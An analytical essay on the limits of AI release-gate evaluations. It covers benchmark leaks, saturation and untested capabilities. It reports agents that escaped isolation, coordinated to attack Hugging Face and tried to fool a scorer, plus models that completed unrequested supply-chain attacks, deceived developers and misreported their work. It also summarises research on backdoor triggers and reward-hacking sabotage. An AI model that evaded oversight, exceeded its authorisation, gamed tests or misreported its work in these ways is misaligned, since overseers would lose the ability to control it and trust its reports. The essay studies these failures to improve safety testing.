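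SWE-bench Verified had leaked questions and faulty scoring. It contains 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant either that models had stopped improving or that the remaining problems were unsolvable.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

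The 59.4% is a share of only the difficult problems that OpenAI selected, and amounts to about 82 problems. If no model could solve those 82 without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84% on all 500. The benchmark may therefore have had about 3 points of headroom instead of the apparent 19.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question other models about each problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes or descriptions. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for its announcement, since a leaked benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model.

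These faults can affect safety tests. Anthropic used 45 of the benchmark's harder problems to measure how well Opus 4.6 could work by itself. The model solved 21.24 on average, just under the threshold of 22.5, half the total. If three of the 45 problems rejected every correct repair, the model solved more than half of the other 42. Anthropic describes all 45 as valid, and it already had the safeguards that reaching the threshold was meant to trigger, so little depended on the result. But if a release decision had relied on this test, three faulty problems could have been enough for the model to pass.

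OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation within five months. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If only 70% were sound, at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks, some of which accepted incomplete repairs. Copying may also have raised scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

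Old scores on a sound test can become misleading when a model gets new tools. With Anthropic's standard tools, Opus 4.6 made a piece of AI code run up to 190 times faster. With experimental tools, it reached 427 times. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold improvement takes an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold improvement about 40 hours, so the change of tools alone moved the model from below the 8-hour level to well above the 40-hour level.

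Tests of safeguards also go out of date as attackers improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the new round of tests on GPT-6 Astra used the company's latest automated attackers.

### Judgement in place of scores

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, the model had saturated most of the company's automated AI research tests and all of its cyber tests. To decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted those five, concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met it.

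Anthropic argues that measuring a model's effect on real research could be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. Its staff can see weaknesses that short tests miss, such as trouble managing an ambiguous project for a week. Assessments of biological risk already depend on expert judgement. Anthropic also made the release less dependent on the survey by preparing a report on the model's sabotage risk, to the standard its policy required for models above the threshold.

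METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds the survey weak evidence for it. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even 16 such answers would be compatible with a substantial risk. The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the threshold out. Anthropic contacted only the five staff who gave worrying answers, one of whom never answered the question directly. This resembles rerunning only the tests that an update failed.

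METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own measurements and partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating research. A developer deciding whether to release a new model can't have evidence from months of public use.

METR recommends more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". Those changes would improve the survey but probably wouldn't make it sensitive enough for routine updates. Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and a spread that wide could easily hide a small difference between versions. A release gate would also need a pass mark set in advance, and Anthropic hadn't set one for the survey.

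thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was right but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down". The first part of *Claude Opus 4.6* argues that if a model aces every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that it has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. Anthropic could reply that it designed the tests only to rule the ability out, so a high score leaves the question open. That is logically sound, but it means Anthropic needed harder tests ready before the old ones ran out. thezvi considered every other developer's system worse.

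By July, Opus 5 had exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the old research tasks, and Anthropic no longer counted them as evidence of safety. Anthropic relied most on its researchers' daily use of the model. It also had internal measures suggesting that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress. It publishes few of these measures for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't easily check its judgement.

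In biology, Opus 5 scored about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests. Anthropic judged it weaker partly because of an exercise in which models had 24 hours to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while two runs of an early Opus 5 version delivered 17 and none. Opus 5 wasted hours checking its own work, which is a real weakness, but three runs are too few to rank the models reliably. Mythos 5 is also an uncertain reference point. In its June system card, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called the decision that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

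### A suite that runs out in three releases

In this invented example, a developer uses a suite of practice attacks on company networks. Experts believe that a model scoring below 60% couldn't attack a real company, and a safety margin lowers the pass mark to 52%. To keep the example simple, this ceiling is the gate's only criterion and there is no measurement error. Each update doubles the model's odds of success, which are its successes divided by its failures:

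score = odds / (1 + odds)

| Version | Odds | Score | Can the suite clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 to 4 | 20% | Yes |
| First update | 1 to 2 | 33% | Yes |
| Second update | 1 to 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Third update | 2 to 1 | 67% | No |
| Fourth update | 4 to 1 | 80% | No |
| Fifth update | 8 to 1 | 89% | No |
| Sixth update | 16 to 1 | 94% | No |
| Seventh update | 32 to 1 | 97% | No |

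The third update may be harmless, and a full reassessment might show that it still can't attack a real company. But the developer can't use the suite to clear any later version that is at least as capable as the third update.

Replacing the ceiling with a 5-point limit on the rise from one version to the next wouldn't solve the problem, because the limit would become more lenient as the model became more capable. It would stop the first six updates and pass the seventh, even though each update doubled the odds.

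Anthropic found a similar effect when it made one of its research tasks harder. The easy version asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5 achieved nearly the same speedups, about 69 and 70 times. The harder version starts with code that is already fast. Opus 5 made it 14 times faster and Mythos 5 made it 8 times faster.

### Keeping the suite useful

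A developer needs a *minimum gap* between the latest score and the pass mark, wide enough to cover the progress it expects while experts write a replacement evaluation. If updates in the example come every six weeks and new tasks take four months to write, almost three updates will arrive before the replacement is ready. The developer should have started on it while the reference model still scored 20%. To compare versions, the developer also needs a gap between the latest score and the maximum. In the example, doubling the odds of success adds 9 points to a score of 80% but only 3 to a score of 94%.

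Every test should also have an expiry date. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to decide at the start when they will revise or retire a test. Since scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, six months seems a reasonable maximum before a dangerous capability test expires. When a test expires, evaluators would check for leaks, scoring faults, new threats and better tools, then renew or retire it. A confirmed leak should end a test's use immediately.

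*Private replacement questions* protect against leaks. OpenAI recommends having experts write tests privately, although this costs more. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturated about as much as public ones, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Even private tests become less useful as models improve and as the tests are reused. A developer could have experts write two or three times as many questions as it needs, divide them randomly into sets and keep the spare sets unused. If an update then does much better on the old set than on an unused one, the old questions have probably leaked.

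*Overlap runs* connect the old test to the new one. Before retiring the old test, the developer runs both on the reference model and the latest release. OpenAI did something similar when models had largely saturated its older tests of disallowed content. It built a harder set from cases that its existing models handled badly, and its July card gives results on the new set for GPT-5.6 and four earlier models.

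Anthropic combines dozens of benchmarks into an index that places all its models on one scale. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3. The index is precise enough to track progress over many releases, but not to verify that a single update stayed within a narrow margin.

An overlap run can't show which score on the new test is dangerous. Suppose the second update in the example, which scored 50% on the old suite, scores 6% on the new one, so its odds of success are 16 times lower. Converting the old pass mark the same way gives about 6%, which would block the third update again. The developer can justify a higher pass mark only if experts examine the new tasks and conclude that a higher score on them would still be safe. If they set the ceiling at 30% and the safety margin puts the pass mark at 22%, the third update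 passes with 11% and the fourth with 20%. The fifth would score 33% and fail, so even this much harder suite would last for only two more releases.

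## Capabilities the suite never tests

Harder questions keep a suite useful for longer, but they don't make it cover more capabilities. A fixed suite covers only the dangers its designers thought of and had the resources to test. The developer in the last example would still be measuring only attacks on company networks, so an update that had become much better at another dangerous task would pass.

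### Three gaps

Developers sometimes leave out a danger they know about, usually because testing it would take too much money or time. Human trials are likely to be skipped for this reason. For the July GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI relied on earlier laboratory trials with people and acknowledged that new ones might change its conclusion. OpenAI's own tests also leave out chemical weapons. All seven of its tests for biology and chemistry are biological, because the company prioritizes the threats it considers more severe.

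More often, developers test a known danger by proxy. They measure an easier skill that experts believe goes with the dangerous one, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment instead of making a weapon. The suite misses the danger if a model improves at the dangerous task but not at the proxy. AISI, for example, tested Sol on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, but warned that real company networks are larger and more complex. An update could get better at handling that complexity without scoring higher on the simulation.

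The third gap is a danger that nobody listed. A developer can see that a human trial is missing or that a proxy is crude, but it has no such warning about a test that nobody thought of.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a hacking test that also appears in the GPT-5.6 system card. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

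Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

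The agents also divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. METR examined 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own task but gave the others useful information. According to METR, the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. These findings are somewhat approximate because some activity was missing from the data and the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

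An invented example shows why sharing results matters so much. Suppose an attack has ten steps and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each. Working alone, it completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). If 16 agents each make one separate attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1.6%. But if all 16 try the first step, share any success and move on together, the chance of finishing is:

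(1 − 0.5¹⁶)¹⁰ ≈ 99.98%

A test that gives a model 16 separate attempts, as OpenAI's cyber range does, would rate this attack as nearly impossible.

### Whether anyone had tested for coordination

The evidence suggests that no release evaluation had included a test in which separate agents could find and help one another, and OpenAI's July card lists none. The closest is SecureBio's assessment, in which Sol coordinated *subagents*, helpers that a model starts and directs within a single task. Irregular, an AI security company that also tested Sol, still found it limited at orchestrating attacks. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the coordination unexpected and plans to expand its evaluations of how agents interact.

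Some OpenAI staff had already seen agents communicating, however. An internal team noticed message-board activity in May. On 27 June, twelve days before the GPT-5.6 release, responders linked suspicious network traffic to agents using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp how significant the messages were. The suite lacked a test for this danger partly because nobody had used these observations to create one.

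The incident is an imperfect example of a release gate failing. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, so it didn't have to pass a release test. But agents running GPT-5.6 also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, the day after the main message board appeared. The incident also involved both an ability to cooperate and a willingness to do so without permission, and a capability test measures only the ability.

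Even specialists hadn't expected the Hugging Face attack. One of the investigators wrote a post about it, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The evaluation is a sensible response to part of the incident, but as OpenAI describes it, it doesn't measure what several agents can do together.

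### Do abilities rise together?

A defender of fixed suites can accept all of this and still think the release test works, because models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. A large gain in an untested ability should therefore raise some of the general scores, and a large hidden gain is unlikely if they are all flat. This argument is attractive because it also covers dangers nobody has listed.

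Scores from one release show that related abilities do not always change together. The table compares GPT-5.5 with the July version of Sol, using results from OpenAI's July card.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design | Protein binding | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Biological design | DNA design | 13.8% | 13.7% |
| Biological design | Viral shells (correlation) | 0.528 | 0.529 |
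| Cybersecurity | AISI's 32-step network attack | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Cybersecurity | Irregular's short network attacks | 100% | 98% |
| Health | HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Health | HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 |

In each field, scores rose clearly on one test and barely changed on another. Some of the flat tests had little room to show a gain. Irregular's short attacks were already saturated, and OpenAI thinks HealthBench is close to the point where only noise separates frontier models. The protein gain may be partly luck, since GPT-5.4 had scored 3.5% and GPT-5.5's 0.4% may have been unusually low. Luck is less likely to explain the network attack result, because two equally good models would differ by five or more successes out of ten at most about 4% of the time. But the DNA and viral-shell tests had plenty of room to improve, and a developer that ran only those two would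 have missed the protein gain.

This was a major release, and Sol was better than GPT-5.5 at many things, so the table shows only that abilities rise unevenly. It doesn't show that one ability can jump while general scores stay the same. The GPT-6.2 release comes closer to showing that, because Astra and Sol made similar gains on a general office test but only Astra crossed the threshold for AI self-improvement.

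Even a strong correlation leaves room for surprises. Suppose that the gain on a dangerous test varies from update to update with a standard deviation of 10 points, that it follows a bell curve, and that its correlation with the general gain is *r*. Once the developer knows the general gain, the remaining spread is:

remaining standard deviation = 10 × √(1 − *r*²)

With *r* = 0.9, it is still 4.4 points. Even if the expected gain is zero when the general score is flat, the dangerous score will rise by more than 5 points in about one update in eight. Reducing that to one in a hundred would require a correlation of about 0.98.

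Narrow training makes the inference even weaker, because it can improve one ability without improving the rest. OpenAI trains its frontier models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes this training generalised, so that agents began to improvise their own channels when the tool was switched off. A benchmark that scores one model working alone would barely detect the change. The model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so its size would have been little warning either.

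The defence is reasonable for a light update to a model's style, where the training does not particularly strengthen any one dangerous skill. It is weak for updates trained on hacking, laboratory work or cooperation between agents, which are the updates where a developer needs it most.

### A coverage table

Developers can reveal the first two gaps by listing threat scenarios alongside the tests for each. The first seven scenarios below come from the risk categories and threat models in OpenAI's July card, and the last comes from the incident. "Empty" means the card lists no capability test of that kind for the release.

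| Threat scenario | Close to the real task | Proxy tests | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known biological weapon | Empty (earlier human trials only) | Four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | SecureBio's knowledge tests |
| An expert develops a new biological threat | Empty | Protein binding, DNA design and viral shells | SecureBio's agent tasks |
| Someone makes a chemical weapon | Empty | Empty (biology scores stand in) | Empty |
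| An attack on industrial control systems | Empty | Hacking challenges and web attacks | AISI's simulated networks |
| A self-spreading attack on widely used software | VulnLMP, for finding and exploiting the flaw | ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro | Irregular's tests on current products |
| A multibillion-dollar intrusion into banking systems | Empty | Hacking challenges and web attacks | AISI's simulated networks |
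| AI research without human researchers | 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Four tasks in training models and speeding up code | METR's time horizon, which METR didn't consider robust |
| Separate agents join forces without permission | Empty | Empty | Empty |

An empty cell in the second column may be justified, since nobody can responsibly test a model by having it build a weapon or rob a bank. A row with no test of its own is more serious, because passing the suite then provides almost no evidence about that scenario. Before using the suite as a release test, the developer should add a test for that scenario or record why it accepts the gap and who made that decision.

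The table can't show scenarios that nobody has written down, but comparing it with other companies' lists is an easy way to find some of them. thezvi complained that OpenAI's cards leave out many things that Anthropic's include.

### Looking beyond the list

*Open-ended testing* means letting testers explore a model without a fixed set of questions. Measure 3.2 of the EU's Code of Practice requires it in a full assessment. OpenAI did some before releasing Sol, by having the model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI then searched the results for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none.

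That search could not have found agents working together, because each conversation contained only one model. To look for coordination, testers would need to run many agents at once, with long time limits and some impossible tasks. OpenAI's data support this design, since agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the message board more often. The environment would also have to be much better sealed than the one in July.

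Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. If something happens in one conversation in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An open-ended test has no score to compare with a pass mark, so the release gate needs a different rule: if testers find a serious capability that isn't in the coverage table, the update isn't released until someone has assessed that capability.

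Outside red teams bring different assumptions from the developer's. While AISI was measuring Sol's hacking ability, it gave the model an impossible task, and Sol ran code on an external service, setting off a security alert at the institute. A similar but larger incident later happened at OpenAI. Outside teams still depend on what the developer gives them. SecureBio could probe more deeply because OpenAI disabled its biological content filters, but a team with access to only one copy of a model cannot discover how it behaves among a thousand copies.

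The developer can also review what the model learned in training, including which actions earned a reward. After the incident, OpenAI used AI models' written reasoning to search millions of past runs. It found rare cases in which agents had set up their own communication channels during training, and the training had reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, but a reviewer who only counted cases would have missed this because the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

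OpenAI knew what to search for. Reviewers working before an update would not, so they would have to take each skill that training rewarded and ask how someone could misuse it. For the collaboration tool, that question leads fairly directly to the last row of the table. Tracing a habit back to its source is slower. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish after incidents whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

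A *random draw from a larger pool of tests* helps with dangers that the developer left out of the suite because of cost. The developer might keep 100 extra tests and, once the update is final, draw 20 to run on both the update and the reference model. The training team can't predict which tests will be drawn, so it can't prepare for them specifically. If a dangerous gain would show up in only one of the 100 tests, a single draw has a 20% chance of including that test. If it would show up in five, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 68%. If ten updates all have the gain that only one test would show, the chance of drawing that test at least once rises to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), although by then several dangerous versions may already be public.

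Tests drawn from the pool should therefore supplement the tests for the gravest threats, which have to run every time. Drawing tests also doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of, because the pool contains only tests that someone has devised.

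## Behaviour that gets worse while capability tests pass

Even a test suite that covered every dangerous capability would measure only what a model can do. An update can have the same capabilities as its predecessor and still refuse harmful requests less often, mislead users more or do things nobody asked for.

When someone tries to misuse a model, the risk from one request is roughly:

chance of harmful help = chance that the model complies × chance that it then succeeds

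A capability test measures only how often a model succeeds when it attempts a task, and good evaluators keep refusals from affecting the result. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a harmful task. If it complies with 5% of requests for that task, a misuser gets working help 1% of the time. If an updated version complies with 15%, the misuser gets working help 3% of the time, but the capability score stays at 20%.

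Behaviour matters just as much when the user means no harm. An agent that exceeds its instructions once in ten tasks is more dangerous than an equally able one that does so once in a thousand. In a well-known regression in behaviour, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025.

### How training on one task changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can worsen a model's behaviour on subjects the training data doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as those recommending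 violence or arguing that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

The insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause this. Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same code but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. That copy stayed well behaved. One explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like an assistant that deceives people who trust it, and it then acted that way on other subjects too.

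They also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. This version gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a behavioural test without the phrase would have missed the misalignment.

Later experiments produced the effect more easily. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. OpenAI researchers reported more encouraging results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They linked the effect to an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters, and restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless training examples, though a developer would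 have to notice the problem before applying this repair.

Developers don't normally train products on sabotaged code, but they do reward models for passing automated tests, and models sometimes pass by cheating. Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Its researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's own training where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

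Safety training with chat-style prompts made that model behave well in chats but did not stop it from misbehaving in agent tasks. The researchers had made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the 12% figure is not an estimate for commercial models. A release test that checked behaviour only in chats could still have approved this model.

### How an unchanged average hides new failures

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. An average can stay the same despite many negative flips, because cases that improved cancel them out. In this invented example, testers put both versions through the same 2,000 risky conversations:

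| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 1,830 | 70 |
| Old version unsafe | 70 | 30 |

Both versions are safe in 95% of the conversations, but 70 of the new version's 100 failures did not occur in the old version. Filters that the developer built around the old failures may not catch these 70.

The flips matter most when they are concentrated in one area. Suppose 200 of the conversations are about self-harm and the old version handled 190 of them safely. The update handles 40 of those 190 unsafely, but handles 5 of the other 10 safely. The self-harm score falls from 95% to 77.5%, while improvements elsewhere keep the overall score at 95%.

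Some flips are noise, and testers can estimate how many by running the old version twice. If the old version shows 25 negative flips against itself and the update shows 70, about 45 remain to be explained. Someone should then read the conversations that flipped, since the count doesn't show whether the update gave a clumsy answer or a dangerous one.

### The self-harm score in August 2026

In just one kind of test, OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 did worse on self-harm than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced in ChatGPT. The tests measured the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy.

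| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply to a hard prompt | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Prompts with images | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| Hard prompts for users under 18 | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Long conversations with a simulated user | 96.7% | 90.1% |

In the last test, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes and pushes it towards a harmful reply, and graders check every reply instead of only the final one. The share of bad replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, which OpenAI describes as a statistically significant regression. Luna's share was almost as high, at 8.9%. The other three tests alone would not have shown the problem.

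OpenAI released both models anyway. It doesn't say why it accepted the result, but it reports that bad responses about self-harm did not increase during "online experimentation", meaning trials with real users. It also promised to investigate after launch why the two kinds of test gave different results.

The online result deserves weight because OpenAI built the offline test from situations that its models already handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI also runs its hard-prompt evaluations without ChatGPT's filters. If it ran this test the same way, those filters may have stopped the additional bad replies in ChatGPT.

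But an online experiment can miss a real increase if the behaviour is rare. Suppose one message in 100,000 normally gets a bad reply about self-harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of that rate, OpenAI would need about 620,000 messages to each version. To detect a 50% increase, it would need about 6.2 million. ChatGPT has enough traffic for either, so the trial may have been large enough, but readers can't check because OpenAI gives neither the rates nor the number of conversations.

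The two tests also measure risk to different people. Most ChatGPT users never have a long, desperate conversation about suicide, so an average across all users could stay the same while the replies got worse for the few who do. The online result is reasonable evidence that harm didn't increase much overall, but weaker evidence about the people the offline test was built to represent. The trial also exposed some of those people to the new model before anyone had explained the regression.

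The August score was still better than the 85.2% that GPT-5.5 Instant had scored in May, but the update lost more than half of the gain that users had received in June. Under a gate, OpenAI would have fixed the online trial's sample size beforehand, required both tests to pass, and held the release until someone had explained why the results conflicted.

### Three tests that disagree about GPT-6 Astra

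For GPT-6 Astra, the tests disagreed even about the direction of the change. Each of these compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident: exceeds its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks: serious flags for misbehaviour | 73 | 34 |
| AISI's simulation: completes an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

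A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested Astra and GPT-5.5 in a simulation, with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack.

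The gap between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI ran both models equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits the two percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If the runs were independent, two models with the same tendency to attack would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Astra's requests for permission are harder to interpret. It often asked before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that rewarded asking for permission would have scored Astra as better behaved than the other two models. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

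According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently, which could have made the rate too high or too low. Astra would also have had more trouble completing these attacks with its normal safeguards, so 29.2% isn't a forecast of what customers will see.

OpenAI reports that in its coding simulation, which covered more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result and AISI's can both be right, because ordinary coding work rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords, as the software security company Socket points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one serious case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack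 messages.

The test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident looks for much the same misbehaviour as AISI's. A developer that used OpenAI's test as its only behavioural test would have concluded that the problem of overstepping was solved. AISI recommends learning from past incidents but warns that testers also have to find failures that earlier models never showed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2

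In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, and none of the reported reasons concerns a dangerous ability. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it described its work to users, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken.

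Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a job is done. But it could continue without asking the user and use outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist when a task gets difficult.

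This trade-off makes general scores especially misleading. Suppose an agent lacks permission to open a file it needs. If it looks for a way around the restriction, it may finish the task and earn a point, but if it stops to ask, it may earn nothing. Training for higher completion rates could therefore reward the behaviour that OpenAI later found unacceptable. This is only a possible explanation for the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

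GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed seven weeks later. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by thezvi, they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, an agent that couldn't run half of a program's tests might report that the program was finished without mentioning the missing tests, and the user would then rely on unchecked work.

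OpenAI's changes to the models' refusals only partly made up for their weaker resistance to jailbreaks, according to thezvi. A model changed to refuse more attacks may also refuse more legitimate research, so the developer should rerun both the capability and the behavioural tests on the changed model.

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its work, then released GPT-6.2 Astra although it did so more often than GPT-6 Astra. The decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.1's misreporting may have been much worse and it also exceeded its scope. But the press reports on GPT-6.1 contain no scores, so outsiders can't compare it with GPT-6.2.

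### Replaying past conversations

The rewriting of past conversations that OpenAI used to look for new misbehaviour in Sol can also show how often a model is likely to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, called Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove identifying information.
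2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the real rates, but used an improvement to the system made after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

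The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual hard prompts in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases and the hard prompts in 7, which is close to chance. This gives OpenAI some reason to distrust hard tests as forecasts of ordinary use, as it seems to have done in August. However, the comparison didn't include OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm.

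The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 bad replies per 100,000 might correspond to a real rate of 10. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, though it came closer in 11 of 20 categories. It also came closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which matter most to a release test.

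The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the service, no GPT-5.4 forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

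Such forecasts are too inaccurate for a gate to enforce a narrow limit. If the gate allowed a behaviour to become 1.5 times as common, a typical forecasting error would be as large as the allowance. The developer could reduce the problem by running the reference model through the same simulation, because a fault in the simulation may affect both models equally.

Other limits concern what the simulation leaves out:

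- It can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one message in 200,000.
- The sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who don't let OpenAI use their data.
- Old conversations contain no examples of people using a new tool.
- The candidate writes only one reply, so the simulation could miss a conversation that goes wrong gradually, as in the self-harm test. Preliminary trials with several replies didn't improve the forecasts much.

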